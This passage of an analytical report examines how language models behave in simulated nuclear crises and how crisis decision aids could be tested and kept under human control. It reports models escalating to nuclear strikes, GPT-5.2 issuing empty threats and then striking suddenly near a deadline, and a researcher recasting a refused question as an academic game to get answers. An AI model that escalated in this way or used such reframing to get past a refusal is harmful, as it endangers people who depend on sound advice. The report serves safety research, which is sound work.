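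Some experiments also leave out the most cautious response, which is refusing to take part. When Touchent asked directly about nuclear use, several models declined to answer, especially Claude Sonnet, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. In his 2025 study, Payne left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often declined to make the military decisions. Results from models that agreed to take part may overstate how readily models in general would recommend force. But a decision aid that refuses to answer has not advised restraint, and an impatient user might rephrase the question, as Touchent did.

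Payne published the results of his tournament in February 2026, and Touchent ran his tests on 1 March. Their figures do not cover models released in the second half of that year, which could be more or less restrained.

### How much do instructions matter?

Researchers have proposed at least five causes of escalation: the wording of prompts, the goals of the game, the menu of moves, training on feedback, and an imbalance in the training text. They have tested prompts directly and have partly tested goals and feedback training. The effects of the menu and the text imbalance are still conjecture.

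In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B. In one version, they told the model to write about de-escalation strategies before choosing its actions. The instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 and cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76. Nuclear strikes fell from roughly six across ten games to none.

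The countries still became more aggressive as the game went on. On the last day their average score was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the instruction. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether restraint helped or harmed the countries' interests, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well. They regarded Mistral-7B as a hard case because it had less safety training than better-known models, but its original average was already below GPT-4's 9.8 in Rivera and colleagues' game. One small model in one scenario is limited evidence for their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

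Other instructions had weaker effects. When Elbaum and Panter asked the model to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others, the average fell to 4.61. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%. The average fell to 3.33 when they set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, close to zero. Some of the escalation in these games may therefore come from a model producing, by chance, an action it would usually avoid. Such an action could still be a nuclear strike, but developers can easily lower the temperature.

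Touchent also found that language affected how often the model launched, even when the content of the prompt stayed the same. In the scenario where Alpha was winning, he told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%. The instruction to reason in English itself raised the launch rate, since without it the model had launched in only 40% of runs with an English prompt.

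The direction of these effects is hard to predict. French prompts cut Sonnet's launch rate to zero when Alpha was winning, but raised Gemini Pro 3.1's from 53% to 100%. In Payne's 2025 study, models chose to escalate 12 times in about 245 decisions when they read a border dispute in French, and never when they read it in English. A military that tested a decision aid in one language could not assume it would behave the same way for an ally using another.

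### Goals and menus

League and Dawson's final game is the most direct evidence that goals matter. The nuclear strikes began when Red received its goal, and the players had no menu before or after that change. The small number of runs is a serious weakness, since the earlier versions might have turned violent in more runs.

Rivera and colleagues had tried something similar by removing the countries' goals from the prompt. This significantly reduced violent and nuclear actions by GPT-3.5 but not by GPT-4 or Claude 2.0, which had taken almost no such actions before the change and so had little room for a reduction. The average escalation score did not change significantly for any of the three models.

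Instructions that include restraint can also make a model more aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues tested their models with and without the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included these priorities. It may have given more weight to protecting the crews than to avoiding escalation, as the ranking implied it should. Real commanders also receive conflicting instructions, but they can ask what the president meant.

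Nobody has run the same crisis with and without a menu and changed nothing else. Existing results suggest that a menu is neither necessary nor sufficient for escalation. League and Dawson's players used nuclear weapons without one, while the models in Payne's 2025 study had one and nearly always avoided its most forceful option. A menu could still influence choices by reminding a model of weapons it would not otherwise have mentioned. Ten of the 30 options in Payne's tournament involved nuclear weapons.

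### Does training on feedback produce restraint?

In feedback training, developers reward a model for answers people prefer. Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without this training. In simulations with a neutral start, nuclear strikes made up 7% of its actions, compared with none for GPT-4. GPT-4-Base justified one full nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

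This seems to show that feedback training makes models much more restrained, but GPT-4-Base was also bad at following instructions. It sometimes wrote "blahblah blahblah blah" or the opening text of *Star Wars* where it should have explained its reasoning. A player that picked at random from 27 actions would choose each one 3.7% of the time, so if two of the actions were nuclear, about 7% of its choices would be nuclear. The extra training may have taught GPT-4 to avoid nuclear war, or only to play the game properly.

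Payne suspects that feedback training explains GPT-5.2's behaviour in his tournament. If human raters reward harmless answers, a model may learn to avoid escalation even when escalating would win. He thinks this creates a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat can overcome. He points out that GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets even in its most extreme moves, and that it never chose full nuclear war. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the link, because GPT-5.2 may also differ from the other models in many ways.

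According to Panda and Reddie, Payne hypothesizes that feedback training makes models prone to escalate. His paper suggests nearly the reverse, that the training restrains GPT-5.2 but the restraint fails under pressure. Developers would need to remove or redesign feedback training if it caused escalation, but if it produces a restraint that fails near a deadline, they would need to include more deadlines in training and testing.

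### Does strategic writing underrepresent restraint?

Rivera and colleagues proposed, as a hypothesis for others to test, that models escalate because of their training data. Scholars of international relations mostly study how conflicts escalate, so a model trained on their work might be biased towards escalation. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the team, said that the models seemed to understand escalation but not de-escalation, and added, "We don't really know why that is." The Decoder, a technology news site that reported her remarks, gave the Cuban missile crisis as an example of a peaceful outcome that writers rarely cover in detail, although few crises have received more attention.

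Panda and Reddie argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy, by Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and others, explain how threats and commitments work, while research on nuclear decisions concentrates on leaders who are already considering nuclear use. They find much less writing about how to calm an intense conventional war or end a nuclear war after the first few strikes. They add that strategic writers prefer victory to defeat, and they urge their colleagues to write more about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war.

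They also point out that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence works only if opponents believe the threat. Officials express their doubts in private, and those conversations rarely end up in a model's training data. This part of the argument is especially persuasive because it explains why the public record would be biased in one direction. It fits well with the RAND games of the 1950s, in which people who were bold in their writing played cautiously.

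If Panda and Reddie are right, a model that imitated what leaders did in nuclear crises would mostly hold back, but one that imitated what governments and strategists wrote might carry out the threat.

So far the argument is only plausible. Neither Rivera and colleagues nor Panda and Reddie measured how much of any model's training data concerns threats and how much concerns restraint, and none of these experiments changed the training data to test its effect. An excess of writing about threats also cannot cause escalation on its own, because with the same training data Claude Sonnet 4 avoided escalation in 2025 and crossed the nuclear threshold in Payne's tournament. The training data may instead supply arguments for both escalation and restraint, and the goal or the prompt may determine which ones a model uses.

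Touchent's results offer some indirect support for this kind of influence. When Claude Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned civilian deaths and moral consequences, neither of which was in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings has given nuclear weapons different associations in that language. But he could not inspect the training data, and the Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 samples of the models' reasoning. The similar effect of French on Sonnet is also hard to explain this way.

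Payne suggests that Cold War texts may have taught models to regard small nuclear weapons as usable, which would explain why they drew the line at total war rather than at the first nuclear strike. He adds that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962. He also mentions that the human taboo against nuclear use may be weaker than it looks, because every nuclear crisis on record ended before anyone broke it. In that case, the apparent difference between models and people might partly reflect how few crises people have faced.

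Developers could test the effect of strategic writing by training two copies of a model on the same text, adding many accounts of de-escalation to one copy's training text, and running both through the same crises. League and Dawson's border dispute would be a good setting because their players held back until Red received its goal. Developers could check whether the copy trained on the added accounts still looked for a way to de-escalate after that point.

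## How can anyone tell whether a decision aid underestimates the risk?

Most experiments with simulated crises measure how readily a language model chooses force. Rivera and colleagues scored every action their models took, and a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) presents that scoring system as a way to evaluate escalation risk. But a model's choices do not show what outcome it predicts. A model might recommend an air strike because it underestimates the risk of war and predicts that the opponent will back down. It can also recommend the strike without underestimating the risk, if it predicts a war but has been instructed to win whatever the losses.

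Commanders can overrule a reckless recommendation if an accurate forecast comes with it. A forecast that underestimates the risk is harder to guard against, because it can mislead even a cautious commander who makes every decision himself.

### What Payne's models expected of their opponents

The closest evidence on forecasting comes from Payne's nuclear tournament. Payne compared each model's forecasts of its opponent's next action with what the opponent did, and measured the errors in points on his escalation ladder.

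| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | about 190 | about 180 | about 280 |
| Average size of error, in points | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Average bias, in points | 6 too high | 55 too high | 43 too low |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |

GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated its opponents' aggression. Its underestimates were smaller on average (135 points) than Claude's (172) or Gemini's (179), so the bias came from how often it made them. If those averages cover every underestimate, GPT-5.2's predictions were too low about half the time and the other two models' predictions about a quarter of the time.

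GPT-5.2's record also looks better because of its game against itself. In 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling (125 points), so a forecast could hardly have been 200 points too low. That game supplied 80 of the model's roughly 280 forecasts. Without them, the share of severe underestimates rises from 11% to about 15%.

The averages depend on how Payne numbered the ladder. If a model forecast that its opponent would withdraw to its pre-crisis positions, and the opponent instead sent troops across the border, the forecast would still count as within 50 points. Higher on the ladder, confusing a nuclear strike on the battlefield with one on a base in the opponent's homeland is a 125-point error.

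A model can underestimate an opponent's aggression and still act with restraint. GPT-5.2 predicted too little aggression but was the most restrained model in the open-ended games. Gemini predicted too much and was the only model to choose full nuclear war. Payne suggests that its overestimates may explain its aggressive responses. An aid that exaggerates the danger can also be dangerous, because a government that expects an attack may decide to strike first.

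### Forecasts of restraint before nuclear attacks

Some of the worst forecasting errors came just before GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons. In a contest over mineral rights, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced for five turns and forecast another conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 launched a limited nuclear strike. In a game about the survival of a government, Gemini also forecast a conventional offensive, partly because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to act on its threats, but GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes.

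In a third case, Gemini's forecast was better than the outcome suggests. Gemini forecast a nuclear threat, and the game ended in full nuclear war. But GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which is itself a threat, and only the simulation's accident rule turned it into an attack. Gemini underestimated how extreme the threat would be, though no forecaster could have foreseen the accident. Accidents occurred on 46 turns of the tournament. If Payne's averages use the moves as they stood after accidents, as some of his footnotes do, some of the forecasting error they show is due to accidents.

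According to Payne, the models' output identified the warning signs but still forecast restraint. Gemini's output noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike. The models treated an opponent's earlier restraint as evidence that it would continue, although an approaching deadline had changed the opponent's incentives. A decision aid could make a similar mistake with history.

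However, Payne picked these examples knowing how the games ended, and forecasts of restraint that came true are easy to overlook. In a game of 19 turns, a forecaster who always expected restraint could be right 18 times and wrong only on the turn that mattered, and an average accuracy of 95% would hide that failure.

### Why forecasting a model is different from forecasting a government

The opponents in these games were language models, and GPT-5.2's sudden change near a deadline may be peculiar to that model. A system that predicted the change perfectly could still misjudge a human government, and one that missed it might be better at predicting people, since people wrote or inspired most of its training text. In War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames are a way to study people.

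The forecasts also covered less than a commander would want to know. Both sides moved at the same time, so each model predicted the move its opponent was already about to make, not how the opponent would respond to a particular move.

Payne's results give some evidence of how opponents respond to nuclear strikes. Models used nuclear weapons on 28 turns that were followed by another turn, and the opponent de-escalated on only four of those next turns. An aid that predicted de-escalation after every strike would have been wrong the other 24 times. Researchers could also score forecasts for every option, including those the model declined, by stopping a game at one point, forcing one side to take each option in turn, and playing out the rest of the game many times. This would test the forecasts only against simulated opponents.

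### How a dangerous aid can pass a back-test

Testers cannot rerun a past crisis with the real opponent, and when an aid recommends an attack that commanders decided against, a back-test has no outcome to score. Two invented aids that make forecasts about the Cuban missile crisis can serve as an example.

| Forecast | Aid A | Aid B | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The naval quarantine leads to war | 10% | 10% | No war |
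| Waiting after the Soviets shoot down a U-2 leads to war | 10% | 10% | No war |
| Air strikes on the missile sites lead to nuclear use | 3% | 40% | Nobody knows |

Both aids get the same score because they made the same forecasts for the options Kennedy took. Yet aid A would give a future president a fairly low estimate of the risk of bombing, while aid B would give an extremely high one. Adding more crises to the test would not make their scores differ if leaders held back in those crises too.

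If testers instead scored the aids' recommendations and counted every disagreement with Kennedy as a mistake, they would reward aids for imitating him even when he was wrong. For example, Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed, but an aid that advised against it would lose points.

Leaving out recommendations with no known outcome would be worse. Suppose an aid gives advice on 100 past decisions. In 90 of them it recommends what the commanders did, and the advice proves right 81 times. In the other ten it recommends attacks that the commanders declined. If testers drop those ten, the aid scores 90% whether the attacks would have succeeded or started ten wars.

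Testers can use archives to find some of the mistakes behind a bad forecast. For example, historians now know that Soviet nuclear warheads had already reached Cuba during the missile crisis, so testers could ask an aid how likely that was. A very low estimate would also cast doubt on the aid's forecast for air strikes. But language models' training data almost certainly cover the crisis in detail, so testers would need obscure cases or newly opened files.

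Forecasts of future crises would avoid that problem, but they would take a long time to score. The ICB dataset contains only about five crises a year, and leaders will probably decline the most dangerous options in future crises too.

### A benchmark without correct answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead uses scenarios without correct answers. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. Two international security specialists wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation, and 25 each about arms control, building nuclear weapons, and stopping another state from building them. They drew on published scholarship and on patterns in the ICB and MID datasets, then removed the details that tied a scenario to one historical case. Removing those details makes the scenarios harder for a model to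 recognise, but also leaves them without recorded outcomes.

In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues varied the country the model was advising, and in some versions added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. There were 9,514 prompts across all four subjects. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

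The models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their escalation responses, depending on the model, but nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The country affected the rate of nuclear options more than the added sentences did. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and about 10% for the United States, while the added sentences raised no model's rate by more than about 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, because nuclear-armed states have different doctrines.

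All five answers matched on only 43% of escalation prompts, but even a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt would produce five identical answers on only about 44% of them. Jensen and colleagues also used a temperature setting that allows considerable randomness. The more worrying result is that on 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

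Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer five times on 72% of escalation prompts, more than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency did not guarantee restraint.

### What such a test can establish

Without correct answers, nobody can say whether 8% is too low or 23% is too high. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to compare with the models' answers. They note that experts can disagree sharply, so a useful comparison would need answers from a wide range of people.

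Running the same prompt repeatedly can still show that a model is unreliable. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in one run and no escalation in the next, at least one answer is poor advice unless the two options are about equally good. Repeated runs also reveal behaviour that a single run would probably miss. A recommendation that appears in 20% of runs has about a one in three chance of not appearing in any of five runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing one that appears in 2% of runs, testers need about 150 runs.

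*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. That is true if verifying means ruling such decisions out, but testers can put an upper bound on how often they occur under set conditions. For example, 3,000 independent runs without a recommended nuclear strike would give a bound of about 0.1%. The bound would apply only to situations like the ones tested, and a real crisis may be very different.

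The menu of answers can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 14 of 24 responses about arms control. In all 14 of those, the model proposed cooperating only if certain conditions were met, an option missing from the original menu.

The benchmark records recommendations, so it cannot show whether a model underestimates what would follow from them. But testers can also check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another, even without knowing the right answer. Suppose a model puts the chance that a government will order a strike at 40%, the chance of war after a strike at 30%, and the chance of war without one at 2%. The overall risk of war must then be about 13%. If the model gives 3% when asked for the overall risk directly, at least one of its estimates is wrong,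 perhaps because it based the overall figure on how often past crises ended peacefully. A model can still pass this test if its estimates are consistent but all far too low.

Some military tests do have an answer key. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests models against the law of war, rules of engagement and the American military's ethics regulation. A model could answer every question correctly and still underestimate the risk of escalation, because a lawful strike can start a war. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, gives more weight to severe faults, and some of these are enough to fail a result on their own. Tests of decision aids could do the same, so that hundreds of good answers would not cancel out one catastrophic error.

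### Hiding outcomes that the testers know

Developers could test for the pneumonia error directly by simulating thousands of crises in which leaders avoid force when it is most dangerous. Because the crises are artificial, the developers would know the outcome of every option. They would then delete the outcomes of the options the leaders declined, train an aid on the rest, and compare its forecasts with the deleted outcomes.

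In the earlier invented record, for example, an aid would fail if it estimated the risk of using force in a severe crisis at close to the recorded 2%. It would pass if it estimated the risk at about 50% or reported that there was too little evidence to tell.

Testing a method in an invented world with artificial leaders can show that it underestimates the risk, but a pass is weaker evidence that it would avoid this error in real crises, because the developers decide why the artificial leaders hold back and real leaders may have other reasons. The test also suits a forecasting model trained on tables of data better than a language model, whose earlier training on real history could influence its answers about the invented world.

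### Showing users where the evidence runs out

Even if nobody can recover the missing outcomes, developers can stop an aid from presenting a guess as a finding. They could make it flag any action that leaders rarely or never took in similar situations. The aid must check the action and the situation together. The invented record contains 50 severe crises, so an aid that looked only for unfamiliar situations would not flag another one. But leaders used force in only two of those crises, so an aid that also checked the action would flag the use of force.

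Deciding which crises are similar is difficult. If developers describe a crisis by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether both sides have nuclear weapons, there are 1,024 possible combinations, twice the number of crises in the ICB dataset. The aid would have to flag almost everything, and users would soon ignore it. With four features, each combination would have 32 crises on average, but those crises would be very different from one another. For a language model, the relevant cases are hard to count because its training data are not a list of crises.

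An aid could also report a range, such as the earlier 2% to 98% risk of war if leaders in the invented record always used force in severe crises. If they always held back, the range would be 0% to 4%, because only two results are missing. These ranges overlap slightly, so even here the data alone do not prove that restraint is safer. An analyst might assume that the attacks leaders declined would have been at least as dangerous as the ones they ordered. The range for force then narrows to between 50% and 98%, and restraint looks far safer. If the aid reports the range for force both with and without that assumption, users can see that the conclusion depends almost entirely on it.

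A range from 2% to 98% is little help to a president who must decide by morning, and advisers may pick whichever end suits their argument. Developers could instead make the aid give no forecast when the evidence is too thin. But this would happen in the crises where leaders most want help, and a user might take the missing forecast to mean that the aid found no problems. The rule would also have to cover rankings, because ranking an attack first in effect forecasts that it will turn out better than the alternatives.

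### Bringing in evidence from outside the record

Historians and former officials could estimate what the declined options would have led to, using evidence that datasets leave out, such as officers' recollections. But they disagree, as Podvig and Kalugin did about Petrov's alarm, and nobody can score their answers. Developers could give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers, though skill at predicting troop movements may not extend to a nuclear war that never happened. Averaging the experts' estimates can also create false precision. If half of them put a risk at 5% and half at 65%, the average is 35%, which none of them believes.

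Near crises could make underestimation worse if developers simply add them to the data. If 10% of the 470 crises that Iakhnis and James studied had ended in war, adding their 86 near crises would reduce the rate to about 8.5%. The lower figure is appropriate for estimating how often international tension of any kind leads to war, but it doesn't measure the effect of an air strike and could make the strike look safer to a president than it is.

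Another way to judge a model is to compare it with people. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses ICB data to compare models' actions with those of governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. This comparison can show that a model is more aggressive than past leaders, but a model that matched them exactly could still be wrong about what would have happened if they had used force.

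Human wargames are a better test than the historical record because players sometimes take options that leaders declined. Lamparth and colleagues used one to compare models' choices with experts' choices, and testers could use others to check forecasts. Among the teams in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* that had a secret cyber weapon but faced none, 21% used nuclear weapons. An aid that forecast 2% for those teams would have underestimated the danger in that game. Organisers could also tell randomly chosen teams to launch a limited strike, then record how live opponents respond. That would give testers results for an option missing from the historical record, but the organisers would have to keep them unpublished until after the test.

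Wargame players are not national leaders, however, and a game leaves out many of the systems involved in war. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient" for judging AI in nuclear command, because no current simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis.

### Could more writing about restraint make forecasts worse?

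Adding accounts of de-escalation to the training data might make a model recommend force less often. League and Dawson stress that nobody yet knows why AI models escalate, so this effect is uncertain. The added accounts could also harm the model's forecasts, because a model trained on many stories of opponents who stepped back might expect the next opponent to do the same.

Underestimating the risk is a realistic concern, because GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's open-ended games and also tended to underestimate its opponents. Payne thinks it sometimes projected its own caution onto them. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and missed the possibility that it was deliberate. Writing about restraint would be more useful for forecasting if it explained why each leader held back and what might have changed the decision.

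Users can also supply such material when they ask a question. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, a researcher describes supplying a model with doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and requiring it to weigh escalation against restraint. The researcher's aim is to explore possibilities, not to predict. That limit is sensible, because a prompt can make a model consider a danger without providing evidence of how large it is.

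### An argument that outsiders can check

An article in War on the Rocks proposes that governments agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch, much as civil nuclear regulators set numerical safety targets. Experience alone could not show that a system met such a target. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, it would take about 30,000 years without an accidental launch to show with the usual 95% confidence that the system met it. Developers would have to argue from tests, design and assumptions instead.

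Engineers call a structured argument of this kind a safety case. It ties evidence and assumptions to claims of limited scope, as *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) explains. A worked example for an AI coding agent, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), also lists "defeaters", which are facts that would undo a claim. An auditor can then challenge a particular step instead of having to trust an overall score. A safety case for a crisis forecasting aid might include these claims:

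| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The aid accurately forecasts the results of options leaders took | Back-tests on obscure crises | The model recognised the crises from its training data |
| The aid does not mistake restraint for safety | Artificial crises with hidden outcomes | Real leaders held back for reasons the developers did not include |
| The aid warns users when it has few comparable cases | Tests with rare actions in familiar situations | The aid treats very different crises as similar |
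| The forecasts hold for human opponents | Unpublished games with live players | Leaders respond differently from players |

Several pieces of evidence can share one weakness. A back-test, an expert panel and a language model might all support the same view of the Cuban crisis because they rely on the same histories, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. Evidence from one use may also not apply to another. A model that performs well as a research tool for intelligence analysts would need new tests before a command post relied on it, especially if its instructions and documents were different.

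A safety case can also support a modest conclusion. The conclusion of the coding agent's safety case is only that developers could make a case for using the agent once they have added certain controls and gathered the evidence, not that it is ready for use now. The developers of a military aid might similarly conclude that it can identify vehicles in satellite images but should not be used to forecast the consequences of attacking a nuclear-armed state.

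The value of the argument depends on who checks it. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, advises governments to back principles such as reliability testing with safety standards and oversight mechanisms. Without them, a developer could choose the tests, write the case and approve it. A Pentagon board can waive testing requirements not set by law, so an auditor there would also need the authority to block a system whose case had failed.

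## Does keeping a person in charge preserve the restraint?

Tests cannot yet rule out that a decision aid underestimates the risk of escalation, so governments also rely on the simpler safeguard of having a person make the final decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed this principle for nuclear weapons. But leaders can only hold back if they have reason to doubt the case for force and time to act on that doubt, and the decision aid can affect both.

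### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects seven governments' statements on human control of nuclear weapons.

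| Government | What people will control |
|---|---|
| United States | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2026) |
| Britain | Political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times" (2022) |
| France | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use (2022, with Britain and the United States) |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) |
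| China | The decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the United States) |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" (2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use |

A promise about "informing" a decision could cover warning and assessment, which a promise about the decision alone need not cover. Russia opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it.

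In December 2025, the UN General Assembly called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. United Nations records show 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Six voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Some of them may have objected to the resolution's reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, so their votes do not prove that any of them wants to automate its nuclear forces.

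The newest commitment is broader. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Two months earlier, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

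On 4 December, 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. All nine stayed away from the conference, Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*.

### What the promises leave open

Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon can engage only targets that a human operator has selected and authorised. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the system can begin it without permission. Both terms describe the use of a weapon, not who decides that a radar signal is a missile, chooses which reports reach the president or draws up the options.

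SIPRI found in 2025 that states had not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight. The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human oversight into practice.

The Biden–Xi statement also doesn't cover conventional attacks. If it had applied in 1962, an AI could have ordered the air strikes on Soviet missile sites in Cuba without violating it, because the planned strikes were conventional. Yet such strikes can lead to nuclear use. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons could attack infrastructure linked to nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation. According to SIPRI, nuclear-armed states have begun to account for advanced conventional weapons in their nuclear doctrines. A machine's choice of target could therefore leave another country's leader to decide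 whether to use nuclear weapons, even if both countries had kept their promises.

### How an aid can shape a human decision

If Kennedy had used a decision aid in October 1962, it might have sorted hundreds of intelligence reports, shown him the 20 it rated most important, and listed three options: a limited air strike, a larger one, and air strikes followed by an invasion. He could still have ordered a blockade, but someone in the room would have had to think of it. Kimball worries about "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that neglect more creative solutions.

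The aid ranks the limited strike first and estimates a 3% risk of war from it. That figure might rest on only two comparable cases, as in the invented record earlier. If Kennedy sees only the 3%, an adviser who has a bad feeling about the strike must argue against a precise number.

An aid can also influence a leader who never uses it. An analyst might use software to summarise intercepted messages, a staff officer might draw up options from the summary, and an adviser might present those options to the president. People approve every step, but the president may not know that software chose which messages to include in the summary.

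Time matters too, because people often need it to change their minds. Singer (2026) points out in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that many of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban crisis came in the first days and officials later dropped them. A missile-attack warning traditionally left about 15 to 30 minutes to verify it and consider a response. Singer argues that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which use AI to adjust their flight, could cut this to under ten minutes.

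AI can slow decisions down. In a simulated Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind an AI's recommendations. The delay could help if it exposed a bad forecast, but commanders under attack might not have time for it.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes minimum conditions for real control. Decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. In the imagined case, Kennedy would have the authority, but he might lack the time, the ability to challenge the assessment, and the knowledge that AI had generated it.

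### Do soldiers follow bad advice from a machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Few researchers have measured either in military samples. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

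Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. The table covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

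| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Participant switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| AI's advice was correct and participant did not switch | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The AI gave wrong advice in only about half the rounds, so the first row understates how often people followed the advice when it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues estimated that in those rounds cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

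Kahn and colleagues interpret the second row as algorithm aversion, but it probably overstates participants' distrust of the AI. They say they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But with 236 cadets, their design would produce about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The reported total of 516 is so close to this that it seems to include the rounds with agreement. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI confirm the answer and kept it would count as having rejected good advice.

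Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the source had undergone extensive testing. The same description had almost no effect on the public's answers. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which is reasonable if a testing record is a good guide to accuracy. In this experiment, however, the supposedly well-tested sources were right no more often than the others. Officers could similarly come to trust a crisis forecasting aid because it passed a back-test, even if the test never checked its forecasts for the options leaders declined.

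Accuracy can encourage automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People might therefore find it especially hard to doubt an aid that had been right about 40 routine confrontations, even if the 41st was unlike the others.

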